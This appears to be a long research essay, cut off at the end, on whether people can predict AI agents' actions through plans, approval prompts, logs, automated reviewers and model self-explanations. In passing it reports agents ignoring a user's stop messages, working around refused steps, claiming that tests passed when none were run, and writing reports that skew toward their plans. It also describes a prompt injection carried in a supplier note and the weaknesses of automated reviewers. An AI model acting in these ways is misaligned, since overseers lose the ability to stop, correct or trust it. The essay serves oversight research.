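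What a rate does limit is how often a plain yes-or-no prediction can come true. Someone who knows only the overall rate, and names the likelier outcome, will be right 99% of the time for Astra, 63% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 51% for Grok 4.7, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Someone who knew the rate in each scenario could do better. If Grok's cheating were concentrated in half of the scenarios, a person who knew which half could be right nearly every time. (Separating this kind of chance from a forecaster's own misjudgement takes a suitable scoring rule.)

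The people who write the tests also know which deletion to look for, because they put the other team's file in the cache. A principal who sends an agent to clear a real cache may not know the file is there, and may never think to predict that the agent will delete it. Gray Swan's repeated runs would make it fairly easy to measure how much this matters. Before the agent starts, a researcher could show a principal the instruction and ask in how many of the five runs the agent will delete something that another team is using.

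## Plans and approval requests shown before action

A principal who doesn't know about another team's file in the cache may still learn of it in time if the agent shows what it is about to do. Anything that shows this is a preview. The two most common kinds are a written plan, which the agent presents before it starts work, and an approval request, which pauses a single step until the principal says yes or no.

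A plan covers the whole task, but the agent writes it before seeing most of what it will handle. For a crowded inbox, the plan might be to find messages over a year old, archive the newsletters and report back. A principal who had expected deletions would learn that the agent plans to archive the newsletters instead. But the plan can't show what the agent will do with a forgotten folder of receipts, because the agent hasn't found it yet.

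An approval request appears when the agent is ready to take a specific step, so it can name the exact file or recipient. But it covers only that step, and it may not make clear what the step does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Uninformative requests played a part in 31 of the reports.

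### Six errands and their plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. The results cover 248 people recruited through Prolific, who worked with an agent on six everyday tasks. The tasks were simulated, so no real money was involved. People in a pilot study had rated three of the tasks as riskier: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair. The other three were setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

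For each errand, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then turned each main step into one action, such as a bank transfer. About half the participants could edit the plan first. Separately, about half could approve, comment on or replace each action before it ran. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, one of which could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

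At the planning stage, participants said whether they trusted that the plan could produce a correct outcome. The table shows how the 63 people who could not change anything answered, and how often the agent then got the errand right. Their answers were calculated from the published scores.

| Errand | Researchers' view of the plan | People who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
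| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Good | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Good | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Good | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the good ones 87% of the time. He, Demartini and Gadiraju counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a plan with the top score or distrusted one with a lower score. Participants' trust was calibrated half the time, the same rate as if they had trusted every plan.

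The flawed plans were orderly and covered most of what the user had asked for, and one participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement." The currency plan listed both transactions the user wanted, buying euros and selling dollars, but put them under one main step. Since the agent took only one action per main step, it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. A tutorial had explained this rule, and splitting the step in two would have fixed the plan. But a reader who had forgotten how the agent turned steps into actions would have found nothing wrong with the wording.

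The Japan plan had the opposite problem. It was a good plan, in which the agent would show the user several itineraries to choose from. When the agent ran without supervision, it chose for the user and usually picked an itinerary that didn't fit the request. People who trusted this plan counted as well calibrated, even though the errand nearly always failed. As forecasts of the result, this group's answers were too optimistic overall, since 87% were yes and 54% of the errands succeeded.

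Editing flawed plans helped a little, raising the success rate for the currency errand from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited plans that were already good, and success at setting alarms fell from about 92% to about 79%. Reviewing each action raised success on the Japan trip from about 5% to 22%. Neither editing plans nor reviewing actions made people's trust more accurate, and both took more mental effort.

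A person who judged every plan correctly would still have mispredicted many results. The agent's plan received the top score in 717 cases, but the result was wrong in 235 of them, about a third. In nearly half of these failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong.

All the flawed plans were for the riskier errands, so the study can't separate the effect of a plan's quality from the effect of risk. Every group also saw a plan, so the study doesn't show whether people predict better with a plan than with the instruction alone.

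The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old in 2025. Newer models write better plans and carry them out more reliably, and the loop that runs an agent such as Codex doesn't limit it to one action per step. Users are therefore probably right to trust a plan more often now. But the remaining flaws may be harder to spot, and an agent that works for hours will discover more things that could not have been in its plan. Agents also sometimes depart from plans their users have approved, as some of the complaints on Reddit show.

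Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it shows them, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). This suggests that they read the plans, but they may reject one because they have changed their minds or see that their instruction was vague. The figure doesn't show how well accepted plans predict what Claude does.

### Checking a record afterwards

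People who can't judge an agent's plan might still be able to judge the record of its actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether they can, with 12 people in each. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that browses the web for its user. It lets people edit its plan, asks for approval before irreversible actions, and keeps a record that combines descriptions of each step with screenshots.

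In the first study, people supervised three errands at once. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. One participant believed a record that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed an interface that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it in the third study. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful improvement. When people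 missed an error, their confidence in the wrong answer was 0.85 standard deviations higher than before. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

Participants in these studies judged finished answers with the agent's actions in front of them, so the results don't measure foresight. But a process that looks sensible can mislead people just as a plan can. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had gone about the task in a "reasonable" way. A principal who thinks a faulty run was reasonable will also expect too much of the next one.

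### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of the steps Claude Code asked about, and the company's August 2026 figures put the rate at 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, someone who refuses all 5 and approves the rest will have a 99.5% approval rate.

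In one experiment, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

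This decline fits approval fatigue, in which repeated requests make people less attentive. But about 83% of testers approved the command even early on, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. The testers were working in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, and people may do better when their own files could be lost. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing such requests.

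In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered questions about approval requests, 47.7% said they read them carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so many people seem to adjust their attention to the risk.

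People outside the software industry also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond their instructions. Those asked to approve or reject each action still allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. They approved a call to the airport 88% of the time and access to recent bank transactions 35% of the time.

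These approvals aren't necessarily mistakes. Someone who hadn't thought of calling the airport may be glad that the agent did. In that case the request worked as a preview, because the person learned of an action they had not foreseen and could decide whether they wanted it.

Another group in the study could set standing rules, such as never letting the agent spend money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the agent was about to act. They then approved 67% of the extra actions they were asked about. Yan later added some people to this group without random assignment, so the comparison with the first group is less reliable than either group's figure alone.

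### Harmless steps with forbidden results

Users who read an approval request carefully may still miss that the action is harmful, because the harm can depend on earlier steps. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The request looks fine because the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary.

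*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used this example to introduce a study of four kinds of approval request. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
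| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original restrictions and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information helped, but even with the best version, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. In real use, far fewer requests would be for forbidden actions, so people would have less reason to be suspicious.

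The best version also took twice as long as the short description. At 100 requests a day, a principal would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. Many people avoid spending that time by switching the requests off. Of the 290 reports about mishandled files, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

### Automating the answer

Agent makers have responded by asking people less often. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A second model now checks Claude's riskier actions. If it blocks one, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval.

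The automated reviewer caught 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to go beyond what Anthropic's employees had asked for. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For instance, a request to tidy up some work doesn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

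According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

With automated review, the principal sees fewer steps in advance but may have better reason to expect no disaster. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous command in 1% of runs (an invented figure). If people miss 86.4% of such commands, as the testers did, one will go through in about 0.86% of runs. If the automated reviewer misses 11%, one will go through in about 0.11% of runs. These estimates leave out what the agent tries after a command is blocked, which the principal also has to predict.

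Software could also predict what the principal would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant could share in various situations. People were fairly consistent, especially within a single area such as entertainment. A model that combined each person's earlier answers with those of similar people predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. On the quarter of decisions where it was most confident, accuracy was 94.4%.

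These figures look less impressive beside a simple baseline. People had allowed sharing in 69% of the decisions used for the test, so always predicting "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. When the model had none of a person's earlier answers, it was right only 66.9% of the time. The test also covered only answers of "always" or "never", leaving out cases where people wanted to be asked again, which may be harder to predict.

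A correct prediction of someone's choice may also repeat a bad decision. When the assistant presented unnecessary data as necessary, people shared it 78.2% of the time. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can come from fatigue or a deadline, so it doesn't show that someone wants the same answer in future. Wu and colleagues predict the person's choice rather than the agent's action, so the person still has to work out what the agent will do.

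### Stopping and undoing instead of predicting

Some would say that people don't need to predict what their agent will do if they can stop it or undo its work. Many programmers already work this way. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. Experienced users seem to rely on intervening more. They approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often, according to Anthropic measurements cited in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.

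The argument works well for drafts, archived mail and files with saved earlier versions, but not for an email someone has read, private data that has reached a stranger or a deleted file with no backup. The Virginia Tech students who wanted to see an email before it went out were right to treat it differently from a schedule they could ignore. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction between low-risk browsing, which may need only a log and a later check, and high-impact actions, which generally need a preview or explicit approval. It also recommends that agents use drafts and trial runs wherever a task allows them.

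Even a reversible action can do lasting harm if nobody notices it. Let q be the chance that the agent does something unwanted, d the chance that the principal notices in time, u the cost of undoing it and L the loss if it stands. Then

expected loss = q · [d · u + (1 − d) · L]

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of archiving an important bill. Moving the bill back takes effort worth $1, and missing it costs $50. If the user notices the mistake 90% of the time, the expected loss is $0.59. If they notice it 30% of the time, the expected loss is $3.53, even though the action is just as easy to undo. The experienced users who rated serious failures as harder to notice would have reason to worry about the larger loss.

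A person can stop an agent only if they are watching and the agent obeys. Summer Yue quickly noticed that her agent was deleting emails from her inbox, but her messages did not stop it. Refusing a step can also fail. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, an agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The programmer couldn't tell whether the new approach avoided what they had refused.

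Watching an agent constantly uses up the time that delegation was meant to save. In a preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to look, even though they could take over from the agent. One said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself." The researchers then had agents pause for checks at chosen points during a task. Of 48 people who tried this, 81% preferred it to checking only at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time on average. The agents in this test made mistakes that people had to fix, so the time saved would be smaller with an agent that rarely makes mistakes.

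Choosing when to check requires a forecast of its own. In a simplified version of the problem (not Zhou and colleagues' own model), each check takes c seconds, each step goes wrong with a small probability p, and redoing a step takes r seconds. An error spoils all the steps up to the next check. With a check every k steps, the average time lost per step is about c/k + p · r · k/2, which is lowest when

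k = √(2c / (p · r))

If a check takes 20 seconds, redoing a step takes 30 and the agent errs on 5% of steps, checking about every 5 steps wastes the least time. A person who believes the error rate is 0.5% would check every 16 steps, and would lose about 13 seconds per step to checks and redone work rather than 8. To choose a good interval, people need to know roughly how often the agent makes mistakes, but not which mistakes it will make.

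## Asking the model to explain or predict itself

People can ask their agent to explain something it has done and use the explanation to predict its next choice, or they can ask what it would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. Researchers have tested both methods, mostly with models that answer single questions.

### The simulatability test

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's output on a new input. To test whether an explanation improves it, researchers show an observer a question and a model's answer, then ask how the model will answer a slightly changed question. The observer predicts once without the model's explanation and once with it, and the gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps.

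*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two patients whose descriptions differ only in age. Suppose a model decides that the younger patient does not have heart disease. An observer who knows only this answer may well predict the same answer for the older patient. If the model also explains that the younger patient is young for heart disease, the observer has a reason to expect a different answer for the older one. If the model does give a different answer, the explanation has helped the observer predict it. An explanation that mentioned only normal cholesterol would have left the observer with the wrong prediction.

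Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed judging explanations in this way in 2017, and Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested it with people in 2020. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, then applied it to explanations that language models write in ordinary sentences. They used two measures, both based on the follow-up questions that an explanation lets a reader answer on the model's behalf:

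precision = share of these questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

In one of their examples, a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for sparrows, hawks, penguins and ostriches. If it answers yes for the first two and no for the others, the explanation has a precision of 50%, even though every answer is correct. Generality is higher when the questions are less similar to each other. One way to measure the similarity of two questions is to divide the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, ignoring common words such as "can". "Can penguins fly?" and "Can ostriches fly?" share one word out of three, as does every other pair, so the generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. An explanation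 that applied only to eagles would cover a narrower set of questions and score lower.

Chen and colleagues found a precision of about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on yes-or-no questions. For example, GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, but then answered that pork belly was not hard to find there. Precision was also unrelated to how factual and logical people judged an explanation to be. Training models to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make the models easier to predict.

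### How much explanations help AI predictors

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They took 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on matters such as whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon resign, and whom a car should hit if it can't avoid everyone. The questions in a pair usually differed in only one or two details. Five AI models, four of them also among the 18, made the predictions.

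Explanations raised accuracy for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor that is already accurate has less room to improve, the researchers also calculated how much of the remaining gap the explanations closed. If A₀ is the accuracy without explanations and A₁ the accuracy with them,

share of the gap closed = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%. Across the models, this share ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

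Some of this gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the model's answer. When the answer stayed the same, one predictor, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change 35% of the time without explanations and 18% of the time with them. Someone without this tendency would have less to gain from explanations. Stronger predictors did gain less. Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9 points, while Gemini 3 Flash, which was much more accurate to begin with, improved by 4.8.

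How much the explanations helped also varied widely by subject. They closed 43% of the gap for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where explanations from Google's Gemma 3 models made predictions worse. Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

The kind of explanation matters too. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small models answered questions about short passages of text. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

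| What GPT-5-mini saw | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation the model wrote after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, reworded to read smoothly | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped most, perhaps partly because it covered more of the passage. In one case, the new question was when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model had already written in its reasoning that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, so GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no date. Such reasoning provides as much information about the passage as about the model. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points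 and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, so about three-quarters of the benefit did not depend on which model had written the reasoning.

### People gain confidence but little accuracy

In another study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), Hong and Roth tested people as well as AI predictors. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4). They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. The researchers told them to predict the robot's answer, not give their own.

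Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Seeing a question for the second time might explain some of this increase, but people clearly overestimated how much the explanations helped them predict GPT-4. Ten minutes of conversation had a similar effect in the MIT chatbot experiment.

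The AI predictors gained far more, about 31 points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the AI predictors could apparently decline to predict, while the people always had to guess. Before it saw explanations, the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than chance. Explanations may have raised its score partly by making it guess more often. An AI predictor was still a poor substitute for a person, since its predictions agreed with people's only about 60% of the time on the questions that people answered.

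The reasons participants gave show that an explanation helped when it contained a general rule that also covered the follow-up question. Some explanations left out what the follow-up changed. When a follow-up added a condition about buying a Boeing 737, one participant was "not sure" whether the robot's answer would still hold. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. After GPT-4 compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, one person concluded that it would call police work dangerous and replaced a correct prediction with a wrong one.

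AI predictors can also do well without using the explanation at all. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how smaller programs would sort texts into categories. They chose the texts so that each program was right on half of them and wrong on the other half. A predictor that always gave the correct category would therefore have scored 50%. Yet on several datasets, predictors scored over 70% without any explanations or examples of the program's answers. To do this, they must have matched at least 40% of the program's mistakes, because

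0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.7

The predictors apparently just sorted the texts themselves and made many of the same errors. Explanations then changed few of their predictions. People may find different texts confusing, so researchers can't assume that the explanations that help AI predictors are the same ones that help people.

### Models that predict themselves

A model can also forecast its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models know anything about themselves that an outsider couldn't learn. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and trained a second model to predict the same features from records of the first model's answers. On simple tasks, the first model predicted its own answers better than the second model predicted them, and the researchers took this as evidence of introspection.

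Other researchers have questioned this. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. Every model is most similar to itself, and the group found no advantage in self-prediction beyond that similarity. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reports that the models in the original experiment showed strong signs of introspection only after special training. In an online discussion of *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a summary of the work, one of its authors acknowledged that it is easy to design experiments in which models have no advantage in predicting themselves.

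Training seems to help with some self-reports. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to choose between options using randomly chosen weights for the options' features. The models' reports of how heavily they weighed each feature had a correlation of about 0.5 with the real weights. The models may have learned a fact about themselves rather than observed their own decisions, but either would help someone trying to predict them.

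People usually want to know how their agent will behave across a whole type of situation, such as how often it will break a rule under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested twelve models on nine such evaluations. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, in subjects from law to mathematics. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this in any subject. The table shows how well different sources predicted which situations would produce more of the measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations.

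| Source of the prediction | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model, asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

The third and fourth rows also used the exact test questions. A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general, so they seem to have come from common knowledge about AI. The self-predictions were also flattering. With only a description to go on, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a capable AI agent on evaluations where a high rate was harmful. Leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did not predict themselves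 significantly better than smaller models did.

Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with an inbox would therefore learn at least as much by asking how often a capable AI agent deletes mail without permission as by asking, "Would you delete mail without permission?" Test results for similar models would usually be more informative still. But on one of two evaluations built on τ²-bench, the customer service test, other models' behaviour did not help predict what a model would do (a correlation of −0.09), and the model's own predictions helped only a little (0.11). Information about the particular model would have been especially useful there, because models differed most from one another in this kind of task. The models saw only the opening of each task, so they may have predicted poorly partly because long interactions are hard to forecast.

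Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some of the models' predictions about themselves, but it also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the models behaved before the training.

### Whether agents do what they say

An agent that announces its next steps is predicting its own behavior. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) examined 5,851 recorded sessions of developers using coding agents. In 2,646 of these, they could compare a stated plan with a log of the agent's actions. On average, 27.7% of the planned steps never happened.

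That figure is approximate. The researchers sorted steps into six broad types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so a plan to edit one file would count as carried out if the agent edited a different one. But when they checked a sample by hand, they found that the model that extracted the plans had invented about a fifth of the steps. Dropping a step isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may discover that the step is unnecessary. Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code afterwards when the agent had strayed further from its plan.

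The agents' final reports are a poor way to learn about such changes. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and on average only about one action in eleven appeared in the report. The more an agent strayed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it never ran any. A developer who relies on these reports will overestimate how closely the agent keeps to its plans.

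Agents also overestimate how well they have done. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that, even after finishing their work, agents based on Gemini put their chance of success at 77% but had succeeded in only 22% of cases.

A model's answers about a situation may not match what it does as an agent in that situation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls this the knowing-doing gap. A model can give sensible answers to written moral dilemmas but behave destructively as an agent with conflicting goals. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that people have a similar gap. Someone may sincerely say that they would tackle an armed kidnapper, but few of us would rely on that to predict what they would do. In the simulations in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025), models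 playing people in a game about trust were less accurate when they forecast behaviour further ahead.

### Does it matter where an explanation comes from?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its decision, and plausible if it convinces people. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that models' explanations are highly plausible but questionably faithful. A model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, and they see no reason to think that this process can observe itself. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. And models tend to tell people what they want to hear, which makes an explanation convincing whether or not it is true.

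Mayne and colleagues reply, in effect, that an explanation which improves predictions must contain information about the model, however the model came up with it. To check whether another model could supply the same information, they replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, the model's own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the replacements closed 31.7%. The difference was smaller for the other four model families, but in every family the model's own explanations were better.

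This result supports both sides. The consistent advantage of models' own explanations is hard to explain if those explanations have nothing to do with their decisions. But outsiders' explanations provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of it came from good reasoning about the question, which any capable model could supply. The source of the benefit doesn't matter to a principal who only wants better forecasts on ordinary cases.

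The origin of an explanation matters more in unusual cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that, with equal numbers, it followed "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and women, it had the car swerve, killing the men again. The stated principle would have predicted its choice in any dilemma where driving on killed the men, but it failed when driving on would have killed the women. Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to judge explanations partly by how useful they are, but still hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

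One way around the problem is to turn the explanation into an instruction. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, studied GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of longer answers. Of the details that readers expected from an explanation, 81% to 89% appeared in the model's next answer when the task was summarizing news, but only 51% to 59% did when it was making medical suggestions. The figure rose to 100% when the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation to read before it answered. Someone who likes an agent's reason for keeping old receipts could add that reason to its standing rules. This makes the explanation more likely to be true next time, though the agent may still break the rule or lose it when its context is compacted.

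### From single answers to whole runs

A medical suggestion is a single answer, but an agent makes many choices in a run. An accurate explanation of its first choice may not cover the tenth, which depends on what the agent finds along the way. The tests also change one or two details at a time, while one week's inbox can differ from the next in hundreds of ways.

The same method could work for whole runs. Researchers could show principals the log of an agent cleaning up one inbox, then ask how likely it is to delete receipts, create a filter or stop to ask in a second inbox. One group would see only the log, a second would also see the agent's explanation, and a third would instead see an explanation written by a different model. The agent would then clean up the second inbox several times to test the predictions. If the second group predicted best, the agent's explanation would be worth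 reading. If the third group did just as well, any capable model could have written an equally useful one.

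## Scoring a principal's forecasts

Researchers could measure foresight directly by having principals commit to probabilities and then running the agent many times. With an inbox, the test would go like this:

1. The principal looks through the inbox and writes an instruction, which then stays fixed.
2. Before seeing a plan, an explanation or a run, the principal gives a probability for each action on a list.
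3. The agent follows the instruction in 100 identical copies of the inbox.
4. A program records what the agent did in each copy.
5. The researchers score the principal's probabilities against these records.

The copies have to be identical so that changes in the inbox aren't mistaken for changes in the agent. *SearchHorizonBench* (2026), which tests how much agents gain from searching further, restarts an agent from a saved point and returns a saved response whenever the agent repeats a query exactly. Differences between reruns then come from the agent alone.

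No published study seems to have used this whole design with people instructing AI agents. Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment came closest, but participants gave no probabilities for particular choices. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), people predicted the next five steps of an agent in a simple grid world after watching three of its earlier runs. That agent followed a script and received no instructions. Simulatability tests also differ, because the observer starts from an answer the model has already given.

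### What to put on the list

If principals list the possible actions themselves, the list shows what occurs to them, but they can't give a probability to something they haven't thought of. If researchers write the list, it hints at actions the principals hadn't considered. A study can do both by asking principals what might happen before showing them the researchers' list. To make their list, researchers can take actions from a few pilot runs, add plausible ones that never occurred, and finalize it before the scored runs begin. *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025) similarly registered its question and hypotheses before collecting any data.

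The list also needs an entry for "something else", but this entry can hide a principal's ignorance. A principal who gives it 30% gets a respectable score when the agent sets up a filter for future mail, even if they never thought of filters. Researchers should therefore also report how often the agent made a change that wasn't on the list. A program can find such changes by comparing each copy of the inbox before and after the run.

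Probabilities that add up to 100% only make sense if each run falls under exactly one entry. Since an agent can archive some messages and delete others, researchers might ask what it will do first with a particular batch of old newsletters, or ask a separate yes-or-no question about each action. A single label can miss some of what an agent does. *Read and Ignore* (2026), a study of agents left without an objective, gave each of 93,594 turns one main label, so its main count of files produced left out files written during turns with other labels.

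### Rewarding honest probabilities

Suppose a principal believes that the agent will archive the newsletters in 60% of runs, delete them in 25%, unsubscribe in 10% and ask what to do in 5%. If researchers paid in proportion to the probability the principal gave to what the agent did, an honest forecast would earn 43.5% of the maximum on average, while claiming to be certain of archiving would earn 60%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that this intuitive rule rewards exaggeration. With a strictly proper scoring rule, a person gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe.

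The two best-known rules of this kind are the logarithmic score and the Brier score. If pⱼ is the forecast probability of action j, and the agent takes action i, then

logarithmic score = −log₂ pᵢ

Brier score = Σⱼ (oⱼ − pⱼ)²

Here oⱼ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The logarithmic score is in bits, and it rises by one bit each time the probability given to the action the agent took is halved.

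A yes-or-no question shows why the Brier score rewards honesty. Many researchers count only one squared error for such questions, which gives half the value of the formula above. If the event has probability q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when p equals q. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves the same result with calculus.

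Paying principals for accurate forecasts gives them a reason to think carefully, but they might also write "ask me before you do anything" just to make the agent easy to predict. Ellis and Huang's design shows how to avoid this. Their participants guessed how well the agent would match their choices only after writing its prompt, and a useless prompt could lower their bonus.

Researchers can't pay people directly by the logarithmic score, because a forecast of 0% brings an infinite penalty if the event happens. They can pay by the Brier score, which never exceeds 2. But at a dollar per point, someone who thinks an event has a 1% chance expects to lose only about a fiftieth of a cent by forecasting 0% instead, so payment alone won't make people careful about small probabilities.

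### Scoring the inbox forecast

In an invented example, a principal tells an agent to clean up an inbox. The agent's behavior matches the percentages above, but the principal forecast something different.

| Action | Share of runs | Principal's forecast | Logarithmic score if it happens | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
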